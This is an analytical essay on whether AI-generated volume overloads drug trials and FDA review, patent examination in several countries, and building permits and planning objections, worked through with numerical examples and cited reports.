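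AI companies' drug pipelines have grown quickly. An earlier paper, Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues' *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, shows them growing from a handful of drugs in 2010 to 158 in 2021, including those not yet in trials. Venture capital has followed, with Primack and Rychlewski citing more than $40 billion this decade. Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, reports that one company, Isomorphic, raised $5 billion this year.

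The drug industry already had more candidates than it could bring to market. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* shows that the number of drugs in development doubled while US approvals stayed near 50 a year. Formation Bio has a stake in the argument, because its business is developing drugs that other companies discovered. LifeSciVC's *Biotech Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2025) names other causes of the doubling: the growth of China's drug industry, new kinds of drugs coded by DNA, and more than a dozen years of plentiful investment.

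A surge in AI-designed drugs would appear first in applications to begin human trials. The FDA says that its process for helping companies prepare these applications cannot meet demand, but it emphasises more complex products such as cell and gene therapies, which need more expert attention per application. Companies do not have to disclose whether AI helped find the molecule, so even a sharp rise in total applications would be hard to attribute to AI. For now, an AI-driven overload of clinical trials is a prediction, unlike the measured rise in papers at arXiv and the machine-learning conferences.

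### If Phase 2 cannot grow

An example shows what would happen if the prediction came true. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 1 each year, half of them pass, and there are enough patients and money to start 50 Phase 2 trials, of which 40 percent succeed. The number of drugs entering Phase 1 then doubles, but the number of Phase 2 trials stays at 50.

| Drugs per year | Before | Entrants double | Entrants double and 87.5% pass Phase 1 |
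|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Phase 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Pass Phase 1 | 50 | 100 | 175 |
| Start Phase 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Left over | 0 | 50 | 125 |
| Pass Phase 2, chosen at random | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pass Phase 2, chosen with a weak test | 20 | 25 | 27 |

If companies choose at random which drugs to advance, the extra work produces no extra successes. The higher Phase 1 pass rate, AI's clearest achievement in trials so far, makes the crowding in Phase 2 worse. If the drugs not chosen are kept in a queue, it holds 200 after four years, enough to fill Phase 2 for another four while their patents run out.

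The last row assumes that companies can rank the drugs with a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how well the drugs work. The extra candidates then help, because companies can drop the less promising ones. But getting five more successes this way would take 100 more Phase 1 studies, which would cost about $400 million at Santoro's averages. About 12 more Phase 2 trials would also produce five more successes, at a cost of about $250 million, including the 24 Phase 1 studies needed to supply them.

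In practice, companies can expand Phase 2 capacity somewhat by paying for more sites or running trials in other countries. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, objects that more funding doesn't create more patients or trial sites. This objection is most convincing for rare diseases, where a few trials can enroll every patient who qualifies.

### Will better drugs make trials faster?

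In an interview that Teslo quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, replied that trials will be much faster as AI gets better at designing drugs, and suggested that they might take one year.

Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A trial of an excellent drug still needs patients and sites, and the drug still needs time to act. AI also needs more data from people to design excellent drugs, and that data comes from early trials, so slow trials hold back drug design as well.

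Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is Teslo's main example. Researchers have an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries, which loses bone much as women do after menopause. Osteoporosis drugs have an 83.7 percent success rate in Phase 3. But fractures are uncommon and unpredictable, so a Phase 3 trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

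The case clearly shows that good predictions don't guarantee quick trials. It is weaker evidence that the cost of trials drove investors away, because doctors already have cheap, effective osteoporosis drugs, which would discourage investment even if trials were short.

There is also a stronger version of Amodei's argument, in which a more effective drug makes its benefit easier to detect. The usual approximation for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is

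7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is the share of untreated patients who have a fracture and *p*₂ is the share of treated patients who do. The 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance. Suppose 1 percent of untreated patients have a fracture each year and the drug works from the first day.

| Drug prevents | Patients for a three-year trial | Patients for a one-year trial |
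|---|---|---|
| 30% of fractures | 9,600 | 29,000 |
| 60% of fractures | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Doubling the drug's effect cuts the three-year trial to about a fifth of its size. A company could instead finish in one year with 6,000 patients, fewer than osteoporosis trials enrol now. Amodei's forecast is therefore possible in principle even for a slow disease, if AI produces drugs that are much more effective rather than just more likely to work a little.

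The forecast has two limits. The comparison group often receives an existing treatment, so the new drug has fewer fractures to prevent and the trial must be larger again. A short trial also can't detect harm that appears in the third year, and a small one can miss rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

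Trials can already be short when outcomes appear quickly. The psoriasis comparison needed only 16 weeks to show that zasocitinib was better. Teslo expects investors to favour such diseases, and cites a 2015 study of cancer research. About 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers rested on short-term measures, compared with about half for solid tumours, and private investment was 112 percent higher for blood cancers. The two kinds of cancer differ in other ways, so trial length may not explain the whole investment gap. If it explains much of the gap, a large increase in AI-designed drugs would mainly benefit diseases with quick trials, and those with slow trials, such as osteoporosis, would gain little.

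### Drug abundance

Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who believes in AI drug discovery, argued in October 2026 that "drug abundance" will strain drug development before it helps. In Pearlman's summary of the argument, AI lets small teams design molecules that once required a large company. But the models work best on proteins and chemistry similar to those scientists already understand, so they produce many more drugs for the same few targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the top eight targets.

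Booth expects these programmes to compete for safety laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and expects many to lose to treatments doctors already use. The strain will probably get worse for three to five years before it improves. Patients may still benefit if the best drug in a crowded field is very good, but investors as a group would earn less.

Drug companies do crowd around the same targets, and they did so before the current AI boom. Booth's blog carried complaints about this herd behaviour in cancer research in 2012. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2025) found that about a quarter of roughly 13,600 drug-target pairings involved 37 targets, or about 90 drugs for each. The number of new targets that companies tested each year fell from about 100 before the pandemic to 30 in 2024. AI could make the crowding worse, but nobody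 has separated its effect from that of investors who prefer a proven target.

Crowding also makes failures happen together. Suppose each target has a 40 percent chance of being the right one. If ten companies work on ten unrelated targets, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.6 percent. If all ten choose the same target, the chance is 60 percent. *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025) documents more clustering of this kind, which makes it harder for investors to reduce their risk by backing many drugs at once.

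They also find that lack of money is the stated reason for a growing share of cancelled projects. This suggests that if there were too many drugs to test, companies would shelve most of the surplus before it reached the FDA, since nobody has to pay for a trial. The loss would be hard to see because there would be no record of what a good but untested drug could have done.

Zasocitinib shows that developing another drug for the same target can be worthwhile. It came late to a target that already had a drug, and it outperformed that drug. A hundredth drug for the same target is much less likely to improve on the existing ones, and its trials would take patients away from trials of drugs based on newer ideas.

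### Making room for more trials

The American government's main response is Operation Trialblazer, a Department of Health and Human Services plan to speed up early research. As part of the plan, the FDA launched a pilot to speed up applications on 15 September 2026, according to *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Gwendolyn Wu, 2026). At present, companies usually get one meeting with the FDA to settle questions about safety, manufacturing and trial design. Under the pilot, approved research institutions, such as university hospitals and contract research firms, will advise companies repeatedly while they prepare an application.

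The pilot adds expert time where the FDA is short of it, and it needn't lower the standard if the advice helps companies leave out only unnecessary data. But contract research firms are paid by drug companies, so an adviser may be reluctant to tell a client that its drug isn't ready. The pilot also speeds up only entry into Phase 1. If Phase 2 doesn't grow as well, the result is the middle column of the example above. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca of the trial software company QuantHealth adds that faster review doesn't help a badly designed trial.

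Australia goes further by letting most early trials start once a hospital or university ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. Teslo, who campaigns for easier trials, recommends a similar system for most simple drugs in the United States, but not for riskier ones such as new gene therapies. Australian sites can start about twice as fast, though that figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. The scheme removes one of two reviews, so it relies heavily on the committees' expertise. It doesn't change how much evidence a drug needs for approval. Committees can also become overloaded, but a study can't start until they approve it, whereas the FDA's rule lets it go ahead after 30 days.

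Trials could also use patients more efficiently. If three companies each compare a drug with a placebo, using 200 people per group, they need 1,200 patients in total, or 800 if they share one placebo group. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments similarly compared several drugs with a shared control group. The standard of proof stays about the same for each drug, because patients are still assigned to treatments at random. But if the shared group does unusually badly, all three drugs look better than they are. Rival companies also have to agree on a common design, which may be the larger obstacle.

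A more ambitious idea is to enrol only the patients whom a drug is likely to help. If a drug works in 30 percent of patients, the average benefit in a mixed group is only 30 percent of the benefit among those who respond, so detecting it takes about 11 times as many people. A perfect test for responders would cut a trial of 1,100 patients to 100, although doctors would have to screen about 330 to find them. Mahajan, in *AI After Drug Development*, thinks AI that predicts who will respond matters more than better molecules, because the industry seldom lacks ideas and testing each one is very expensive. Mahajan works for a company that develops such tests for cancer and would consider it a success if the failure rate fell from 95 to 70 percent, which would mean six times as many successes from the same number of drugs. Mahajan concedes that it isn't obvious any of this has worked yet.

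So far AI has helped most with paperwork. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* describes a test in which software cut the time needed to draft a first-in-human application from about 100 hours to 3.7. The companies that made and used the software reported the result, from a sample of two and with no control group. Saving 96 hours makes little difference to a ten-year programme, but faster drafting could add to the FDA's workload if it leads companies to file more or longer applications.

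In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects and help review trial plans. That March, the government had announced about 3,500 job cuts at the agency, while promising to spare drug reviewers. Using software to find the relevant pages in a long application lets staff review more without lowering the standard, but using it in place of a toxicologist's reading may lower the standard unnoticed. This is particularly a risk under the 30-day rule, because volunteers can be given a drug after a summary has left out a warning sign.

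### Accepting earlier or weaker evidence

Some proposals save time by changing the evidence that a trial requires. Mahajan describes a company, Unlearn.AI, that uses records from past trials to build an artificial control group, so that fewer new patients have to take a placebo. This could free many patients for other trials. But medical care improves, and patients in an older trial may have been sicker or had a different diagnosis. These differences can make a drug seem to work when it doesn't. The approach is safer as a supplement to a smaller randomised control group than as a replacement for one.

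Regulators can also accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size or bone density that is meant to predict how patients will do later. For osteoporosis, a trial that measures bone density could be much smaller and shorter than one that counts fractures. Teslo favours more high-quality surrogates and describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as one. The main obstacles were scattered data, too little funding for work that benefits every company, and a slow regulatory process. AI could help with only part of this.

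Osteoporosis also shows why qualifying a surrogate should take some effort. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about 35 percent over four years. It didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures, and patients who took it had more fractures elsewhere. The new bone was dense but weak. Density is a better guide to fracture risk for drugs that slow bone loss, so a surrogate that works for one kind of drug can fail for another.

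AI-designed drugs could make this problem worse. If a company uses a model to search millions of candidates for the largest effect on bone density, it will tend to find some that raise density without making bones stronger, for the same reason that the top scores in a docking screen overestimate binding. A trial that measures only bone density would not detect this failure. A good result on any measurement is weaker evidence that a drug helps patients if the company selected the drug heavily for that measurement.

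When the FDA approves a drug early on a surrogate endpoint, it usually requires a later trial to confirm that patients benefit, and since 2022 it has been able to require that this trial be under way before approval. That limits how long an ineffective drug stays on sale. But the later trial needs the same patients, sites and years of follow-up that a trial before approval would have needed, and patients are harder to recruit once they can get the drug from their own doctor.

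## Patent examination

A patent examiner decides, mostly by reading, whether an invention is new enough for one owner to control for up to 20 years. Unlike a drug regulator, the examiner doesn't check whether it is safe. Applications to the American and European patent offices have not surged the way submissions to arXiv have, even though a patent application is only a document and AI should make it about as easy to produce as a scientific paper.

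### What an examiner does

The most important part of an application is its claims, numbered sentences that define what other people may not make, use or sell without permission. A claim might cover a bicycle lamp with a battery, a motion sensor and a switch that turns the lamp off when the bicycle stands still. The examiner searches the prior art, meaning whatever was public before the application, including foreign patents, papers, web pages and products on sale.

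If one earlier document describes the whole lamp, the claim isn't new. If one document describes a battery lamp with a switch and another describes a motion sensor in a car alarm, the examiner has to argue that combining the lamp and the sensor would have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. This takes longer because the examiner needs several documents and a reason to combine them.

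The examiner then sends the applicant a written decision called an office action. The first one usually rejects at least some claims, and the applicant can narrow them or dispute the rejection. After a "final" rejection, the applicant can still pay for another round of examination or file a related application. An examiner can therefore close a case for good by granting a patent, but not by rejecting the application if the applicant is determined to continue.

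Examiners have very little time to do all this. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, who study the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), put the average at 19 hours per application. The time allowed depends on the technology and the examiner's seniority. Patent Progress (2018), an advocacy site, calculated that a senior examiner had about 12 hours for each office action on a cancer-fighting immunotherapy.

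Under American law, an inventor "shall be entitled to a patent unless" one of the listed reasons for refusal applies, so examiners bear the burden of proof. But no patent takes effect just because the office missed a deadline. Delay can still make the public wait longer to use an invention freely, because it can extend the patent. A patent normally expires 20 years after filing, and the law adds a day for each day beyond 14 months that the office takes to issue its first action, minus any delay the applicant caused. At the February 2026 average of 22.2 months, a successful applicant would gain about eight extra months of protection.

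### The American backlog

The USPTO received 475,233 new applications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up 2 percent from the year before, according to the *Statement of John A. Squires* (2026), the director's testimony to Congress. The table combines his figures with those from a USPTO press release, the government accountants' association AGA (2026), and *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

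| Date | Applications awaiting a first decision |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 576,103 |
| January 2025 | 837,928 |
| September 2025 | 788,229 |
| April 2026 | 776,995 |
| August 2026 | about 756,000 |
| Target for September 2026 | about 688,000 |

The USPTO's backlog grew by about 65,000 applications a year between 2020 and January 2025, or roughly one for every seven it received. The backlog has since shrunk even though filings rose. In April 2026 the office reported that, for the first time in nearly a decade, its examiners had issued more first decisions during the fiscal year than it had received new applications.

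Still, the office almost certainly missed its September target. It would have had to cut the backlog by 68,000 applications in about a month, after cutting it by only 21,000 since early April. Its longer-term goal is a backlog of fewer than 599,000, which GAO doesn't expect it to reach before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share who leave each year rose from 2.9 percent in 2020 to 7.6 percent in 2025, and has stayed there. The new examiners hired to replace them work more slowly.

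The average time to a final decision also rose, by 11 percent between January 2025 and August 2026, which would put it at about 29 months. Squires had expected some increase because examiners were working through the oldest applications first. This explanation is plausible, since the average covers only applications that have received a decision and finishing very old ones raises it. The increase should be temporary. At the current filing rate, 756,000 applications equal about 19 months of filings, so the wait for a first decision should eventually fall towards 19 months if examiners keep up.

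The backlog figure excludes work done after the first decision. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that these requests, in which applicants pay for another round of examination after a final rejection, have "ballooned", partly because the office has got through more new applications. Some of the work has moved to a later stage, and the same examiners have to do it.

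### Where filings are rising

Applications to the European Patent Office grew by only 1.4 percent in 2025, to 201,974, according to IT Brief UK. Growth is much faster in some technologies. *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that new patent families (groups of applications for the same invention) in generative AI increased more in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous decade. People may have written these applications about AI without its help, but the applications can still overload the few examiners who know the field.

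Overall filings rose more sharply in Britain, up 31 percent to 25,144 applications in the year to March 2026, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Patent Office Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The office says it is watching a growing number of AI-assisted applications from people without a patent attorney. Its *Innovation and Growth Report 2025/26* (2026) says domestic applicants drove most of the growth in demand. Some may have filed early to avoid an average fee increase of about 25 percent in April 2026.

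Most of the extra British applications have not reached examiners yet. Applicants have to request a search and later a full examination, and pay for each. The office received almost 6,000 more applications than the year before, but searches rose by only about 1,150 and examination requests fell slightly. More requests may follow, since applicants can wait months before making them.

The number of British applications waiting more than 42 months for a first examination report nearly doubled, from 2,332 to 4,323. According to *New UKIPO figures reveal extent of patent examination backlog* (Clarke-Williams, 2026), the UK Intellectual Property Office blamed rising applications and trouble with its new digital service. But an application that had waited 42 months by March 2026 dates from September 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT came out, so AI-written applications can have contributed only by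 taking examiners' time away from these older ones.

The clearest sign of AI's effect comes from Australia. People without an attorney filed 2,563 provisional applications there in the first ten months of 2025, up from 993 a year earlier, according to the Patentology blog's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025). Attorneys' filings hardly changed. A provisional application costs A$100 and reserves a filing date for a year, but nobody examines it. Mark Summerfield, who writes the blog, infers that AI caused the jump because he can think of no other plausible explanation. In *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (2026), he describes a company that registered on 12 December and filed 158 provisional applications before the end of the year, all naming the same inventor.

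Summerfield found in 2017 that more than 90 percent of self-filed provisional applications led to nothing further. If that still holds, the 1,570 extra ones would produce at most about 157 standard applications, or half a percent of the 30,327 that Australia received in 2025. The filing fee and the need for a second application would keep nearly all of the increase from reaching examiners. AI could weaken this protection if it makes the second application as easy to write as the first. The law firm Adams & Adams reports a similar surge in self-filed applications in South Africa.

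Large companies could create more work for examiners than amateurs do, because they can afford to pursue their applications. Summerfield points to reports that SoftBank has been filing about five times as many applications in Japan as Canon, the second-largest filer, and that AI probably plays a part. AI can also make each application longer, which a count of filings wouldn't show. The USPTO charges extra for applications with more than 100 pages or 20 claims, but the fee doesn't guarantee the examiner enough extra time.

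### What examiners do with less time

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used promotions at the USPTO to test how time pressure affects examiners' decisions. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for an application by 10 to 15 percent, and examiners at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so that differences between strict and lenient examiners would not distort the result.

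After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving every examiner as much time per application as a beginner gets would cut the office's overall grant rate by nearly a fifth.

Examiners also gain experience as they rise, which might help them recognise a good application faster. The study could separate this effect from that of shorter hours, because experience builds gradually while the allotted hours drop on the day of a promotion. Promotions to senior grades are harder to interpret because they also give examiners authority to sign their own decisions. Early promotions change little besides pay and hours, so they are a better test of the effect of time.

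Wolf Greenfield's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025) reports that the USPTO now requires examiners to meet 100 percent of their production goals instead of 95 percent, with no increase in pay. Examiners who used to do the minimum lose about an hour from a 19-hour examination, a third to a half of the time an examiner loses with one promotion. This alone would probably have a small effect on grants. But the office has also cut training, and former officials and the examiners' union told GAO that the changes could lower quality and drive more examiners away.

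The USPTO says it has reduced the backlog while exceeding its quality targets. But GAO found in 2025 that supervisors' reviews probably overstate examiners' performance, so the USPTO's claim isn't strong evidence that quality has held up. A better test would have other examiners repeat the search for a random sample of granted patents, without knowing the original result, and count how often they find prior art that should have blocked the patent.

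In research from 2015, Frakes and Wasserman also found that a growing backlog made the office more lenient, especially in technologies where rejected applicants often come back. Granting a patent is the surest way to stop an application from returning. Wasserman told the Senate that the office grants more patents when it is short of money, because it collects issuance and renewal fees only on patents it grants. A surge in applications could strengthen both incentives to grant, even if nobody decided to lower the standard.

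### China's subsidised filings

Patent filings in China rose sharply before generative AI. Local governments, starting with Shanghai's in 1999, paid applicants' fees, and many added a bonus for each patent granted. Applications for invention patents, the kind that gets a full examination, rose from about 52,000 in 2000 to more than 1.5 million in 2018.

Subsidies account for only part of that rise, since Chinese industry and research were also growing quickly. Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics*, estimated that the subsidies increased the number of patents by more than 30 percent. They also found that bonuses for granted patents encouraged applicants to narrow their claims. Narrow claims are easier to get approved, but they cover less and are usually worth less. Examiners could therefore have applied the standard correctly every time and still granted many nearly worthless patents.

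China's patent office expanded to well over 10,000 examiners and had cut the average examination time for invention patents to about 16 months by 2023. So a patent office can keep up with a huge increase in applications if a government pays for it and gives it years to hire. But China also grants more than two million utility models a year, which are shorter-lived patents that get no full search of the prior art. Courts and competitors are left to identify the invalid ones.

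In January 2021 the national office told local governments to end filing subsidies by June and all other patent subsidies by 2025. It also identified about 815,000 "abnormal" applications that year, and applicants withdrew most of them. Utility model grants fell by about a quarter between 2022 and 2023, while applications for invention patents kept growing.

AI lowers the cost of writing a patent application, but applicants still need a reason to file one. In the United States, the initial fees are $2,000 for a large company and $400 for the smallest applicants. These fees should deter people who have no plan for their patent, unless an employer or government rewards them for the number of applications they file.

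Few Chinese applications are also filed in other countries. In generative AI, where China is the largest filer, only about 9 percent of all 2025 filings sought protection in more than one jurisdiction, according to Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026). But every published Chinese application counts as prior art in the United States, so it adds to what American examiners have to search, often in a language they can't read.

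### Machine-generated prior art

Anyone can add to the prior art without applying for a patent. Companies sometimes publish an idea so that a rival can't patent it, which is called defensive publication. Live in the Future's *Autonomous AI Agent System for End-to-End Patent Prosecution* (2026), for example, describes AI agents that would handle an inventor's dealings with patent offices, and states that it was published to stop anyone from patenting the system. The artist Alexander Reben tried defensive publication on a larger scale in 2016 with All Prior Art, which used a program to recombine text from existing patents into millions of descriptions.

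Two legal tests determine whether such text can block a patent. The document must have been publicly accessible, meaning an interested person could have found it with reasonable effort. A million unindexed pages on an obscure server may fail this test, even though a single indexed thesis in a university library can pass it. To show by itself that a claim isn't new, the document must also be enabling, meaning a skilled person could make the invention from it without undue experimentation. Nobody needs to have made the invention or shown that it works well. A document that isn't enabling still counts for whatever it teaches when an examiner considers whether an invention was obvious.

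A program that combines 1,000 components three at a time can list about 166 million combinations, but most would come with no explanation, so the enablement test should exclude them. The test is less useful for simple mechanical parts, where a skilled reader may need no instructions beyond the list. American examiners may also presume that a published document is enabling, so the applicant must show that it isn't.

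Drug researchers' catalogues contain billions of molecules, some of them listed with a plausible way to make them. Listing such a molecule publicly might block a later patent on the molecule itself, though not necessarily one on using it to treat a disease. GNoME's predicted crystals should be weaker prior art, because the predictions don't include a method for making the crystals.

In April 2024, the USPTO asked for public comments on whether a disclosure with no human author should count as prior art and whether examiners should presume that it is enabling. One argument for counting it is that a patent rewards someone for telling the public something new, and the public already has the document. The argument against is that the public gains almost nothing from a document nobody would have read, and that blocking a patent because of it could discourage someone from doing the expensive work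 of turning the idea into a product.

The consultation also covered how AI affects the imaginary person of ordinary skill whom examiners use to judge what is obvious. This could matter more than the status of any document. If examiners assume that an ordinary chemist has a powerful AI model, they would judge many inventions that now earn patents to be obvious, including those that people made without AI.

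Machine-generated text can also make relevant documents harder to find. If a search returns 100 documents, five of them relevant, and the examiner has time to read 50 at random, the examiner will find 2.5 relevant ones on average. Adding 400 irrelevant machine-written documents to the results lowers that average to 0.5. Search tools rank results, so the loss would be smaller if they ranked the irrelevant documents lower. American law favours the applicant when an examiner finds nothing, so publishing millions of documents to prevent patents could make bad patents easier to get.

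### Search tools, fees and inventors

The USPTO's main technical response is better search. Its examiners have had an AI tool for finding similar documents since 2021, and since July 2025 they have had to use AI search on every application. Squires says examiners now cite foreign prior art more often, which suggests that the tools find documents people used to miss. Examiners still have to read those documents and decide what each one discloses, so better search results don't necessarily save much time.

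In October 2025, the office also began a pilot that gave applicants search results before an examiner started work. A program used an application's text and technical classification to list up to ten relevant documents. Applicants could then narrow their claims or abandon the application early. The office first charged a fee to take part but later waived it, as Pfeiper, Pollack and Werber (2026) explain in *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee*.

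This seems a sensible way to shift some of the checking to applicants, as Google's tool does for authors at machine-learning conferences. But the planned 3,200 applications were less than 1 percent of a year's filings, and the applicants volunteered. USPTO extended the pilot to June 2026 to gather more evidence on whether it worked. To learn much from the pilot, the office would have to compare participants with similar applicants who received no list. GAO found that the office had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of 14 earlier pilot programmes.

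Higher fees could reduce the number of weak applications, and the USPTO raised most of its fees by 7.5 percent in January 2025. Frakes and Wasserman propose a larger change, which The Hamilton Project (2023) summarises. They would raise examination fees to cover the full cost of the work and abolish the fee for issuing a patent. This would remove the financial reward for granting patents and make applicants pay for the work they create. They would also limit repeat applications and give examiners more time. Inventors with little money would need a discount, and the USPTO already has a unit that looks for applicants who falsely claim discounts and deals with people who file large numbers of applications without paying.

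Fees also take a long time to change. Kappos (2026), a former USPTO director, testified that the process generally takes about two years. The office's power to set its own fees was due to expire on 15 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to USPTO budget documents. Villasenor (2024) considers limiting how many provisional applications an applicant can rely on in a later filing. That is more targeted than a cap like arXiv's, which would be hard to reconcile with a law that entitles every qualifying inventor to a patent.

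In November 2025 the USPTO replaced its guidance on inventions that people make with AI. The previous version required a person to have contributed significantly to each claim, judged by a test designed for joint inventors. The new one treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have formed a definite idea of the complete invention. Under both versions, only a human can be an inventor. The new guidance makes the standard clearer for honest applicants, but it will do little to limit filings, because examiners rarely check whether the named inventor had the idea.

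Applicants must also certify that they made a reasonable inquiry into what they file. The law firm Steptoe notes that trusting an AI tool's accuracy doesn't satisfy this rule, even for inventors who file without a lawyer. The rule penalizes careless filings more than weak ideas, as does arXiv's ban on unchecked AI output.

### Undoing a bad patent

A wrongly granted patent can keep a cheaper product off the market or force competitors to pay for something that was already free to use, even if a court would invalidate the patent. If defending a lawsuit costs $1 million, a company that is sure it would win may still save money by paying $300,000 to settle.

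Courts can cancel a patent, but they presume it is valid and require clear and convincing evidence that it isn't. Challengers can instead go to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the USPTO that applies a lower standard of proof. The board is usually cheaper and faster than court, but challengers there can rely only on earlier patents and publications. It received just over 1,400 petitions in fiscal 2025 and issued almost 400 final decisions, while the USPTO grants more than 300,000 patents a year.

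It has become harder to challenge a patent before the board. Since October 2025, the director has personally decided which challenges may proceed, and can refuse one for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as how long the patent has been in force. Squires argues that this prevents repeated challenges and lets owners invest with confidence. But the policy also protects bad patents that nobody noticed until their owners began to enforce them. Davis (2026) reports in *USPTO Making Moves To Handle Surge In Reexam Requests* that more people are asking the office to re-examine patents, which is a separate procedure handled by examiners. Some of the challenges that the board turns away may therefore return to examiners.

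The law professor Mark Lemley argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that brief examination makes economic sense because most patents never matter commercially, so it is cheaper to leave careful checking to lawsuits over the few that do. Frakes and Wasserman repeated the calculation in 2019 with better data and concluded instead that more examination time would save more in legal costs than it would cost. Lemley's argument is also weaker when patents are hard to challenge in court, and AI could weaken it further by increasing the number of doubtful patents a company must clear before selling a product.

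## Building permits and plan review

Approving a badly designed building can lead to deaths, not just the financial losses that a bad patent causes. Building departments are partly protected from a large increase in AI-generated proposals because few people apply for a permit without land, money and a builder. Many departments still have long queues, mostly for reasons that predate AI.

### From the code to a finished building

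An architect or engineer designs a building to meet a written code. On most large projects, that person also signs and stamps the drawings, and so takes professional responsibility for them. The building department then reviews the plans. According to the International Code Council's *Everything you need for a preliminary building review* (2021), an early review covers the building's use, type of construction, height and area, exits, fire resistance and foundations. If the plans comply, the department issues a permit and work can start.

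Inspectors then visit at set stages, because later work hides earlier work. They need to see the steel bars before the concrete goes in and the wiring before the wallboard goes up. After a final inspection, the department issues a certificate of occupancy and people can move in. Seattle's department approves more than 53,000 permits a year and makes about 240,000 site inspections, according to GeekWire's *Seattle to deploy AI to speed up housing*. Software that speeds up plan review does not shorten those visits.

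England decides separately whether a building belongs on its site (planning permission) and whether it is safe (building control). An American permit often combines the two decisions. Most British evidence about AI concerns planning permission.

### What a computer can check

Seattle's residential code requires hallways to be at least three feet wide. A program can check this by comparing two numbers once it has the width. Reading the drawing is harder, because the program has to identify which lines are finished walls and which space is a hallway. Someone also has to state the requirement exactly, as with a computer-checked proof.

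Other requirements depend on judgement. Seattle normally requires a topographic survey if a site has steep slopes. One applicant with a steep site planned work entirely inside an existing basement, so the city's staff consulted their geotechnical colleagues and waived the survey. A program that applied the written rule would have required it.

Some designs fall outside the standard rules. The International Building Code lets an official approve an alternative material or method if it performs at least as well as the one the code prescribes. The applicant has to supply test results or calculations, and the official may need an outside engineer to assess them. If AI makes unusual designs easier to produce, more applications could need this slow review even if the total number stays the same.

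### Have applications increased?

The United States has no good count of AI-assisted building plans. The Census Bureau's monthly figures cover only homes that receive permits, so they leave out rejected plans and repeat submissions. They also don't include how the plans were drawn.

Local authorities in England received 79,600 planning applications between January and March 2026, 10 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to *Planning applications in England* (2026). Planning Portal (2026), which runs the website that handles most English applications, recorded 9 percent fewer full applications in July 2026 than in July 2025.

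However, Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2026) reports that developers proposed 412,130 homes in those applications in the year to June 2026, about 30 percent more than in the previous year. Fewer applications for more homes suggests larger projects, and the government's December 2024 planning reforms are a more likely cause than AI.

Badii, Datta and Kulka (2026) found in *Improving the Accuracy of Housing Supply Data from Planning Applications* that counting every application for the same development separately overstates the number of homes by about 46 percent. AI could add to this double counting if developers submitted several versions of one project. An architect can now generate 50 layouts in an afternoon, but the client usually chooses one before paying the application fee.

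Extra rounds of review are a more plausible source of work. A typical Seattle application for "middle housing", which includes townhouses and other small homes, goes through 3.7 rounds of plan review, so 1,000 applications need about 3,700 rounds. If carelessly drafted AI plans added one round to each application, the extra work would equal that of about 270 more applications. The same reviewers could handle about 370 more applications if AI improved preparation enough to save one round on each. No city seems to have published data showing which is happening.

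### AI-written objections

AI has more clearly increased the number of objections. Councils in England are receiving more AI-generated comments on planning applications, according to the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. Some are far too long or cite policies and court cases that don't exist. Peters's *Drowning in AI tide* reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester in 2025. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes more than 500 objection emails about one application for homes in the Midlands.

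Official statistics count applications and decisions, so they don't show how common campaigns like these are. The Guildford Society's *The War of the AI Tools?* reports that Geoff Keal, whose company runs the Planning Portal, says AI objections are slowing councils down. The society also points out that the backlog predates chatbots.

Objectors used to need a consultant to write a letter that cited the right policies, which could cost thousands of pounds. One online service now sells such letters for £45. Quartermain explains in *Are we consulting with people?* that councils must consider every comment. If an officer spent five minutes on each of the 1,588 Manchester objections, reading them would take about 130 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Software that grouped near-identical letters could save much of that time.

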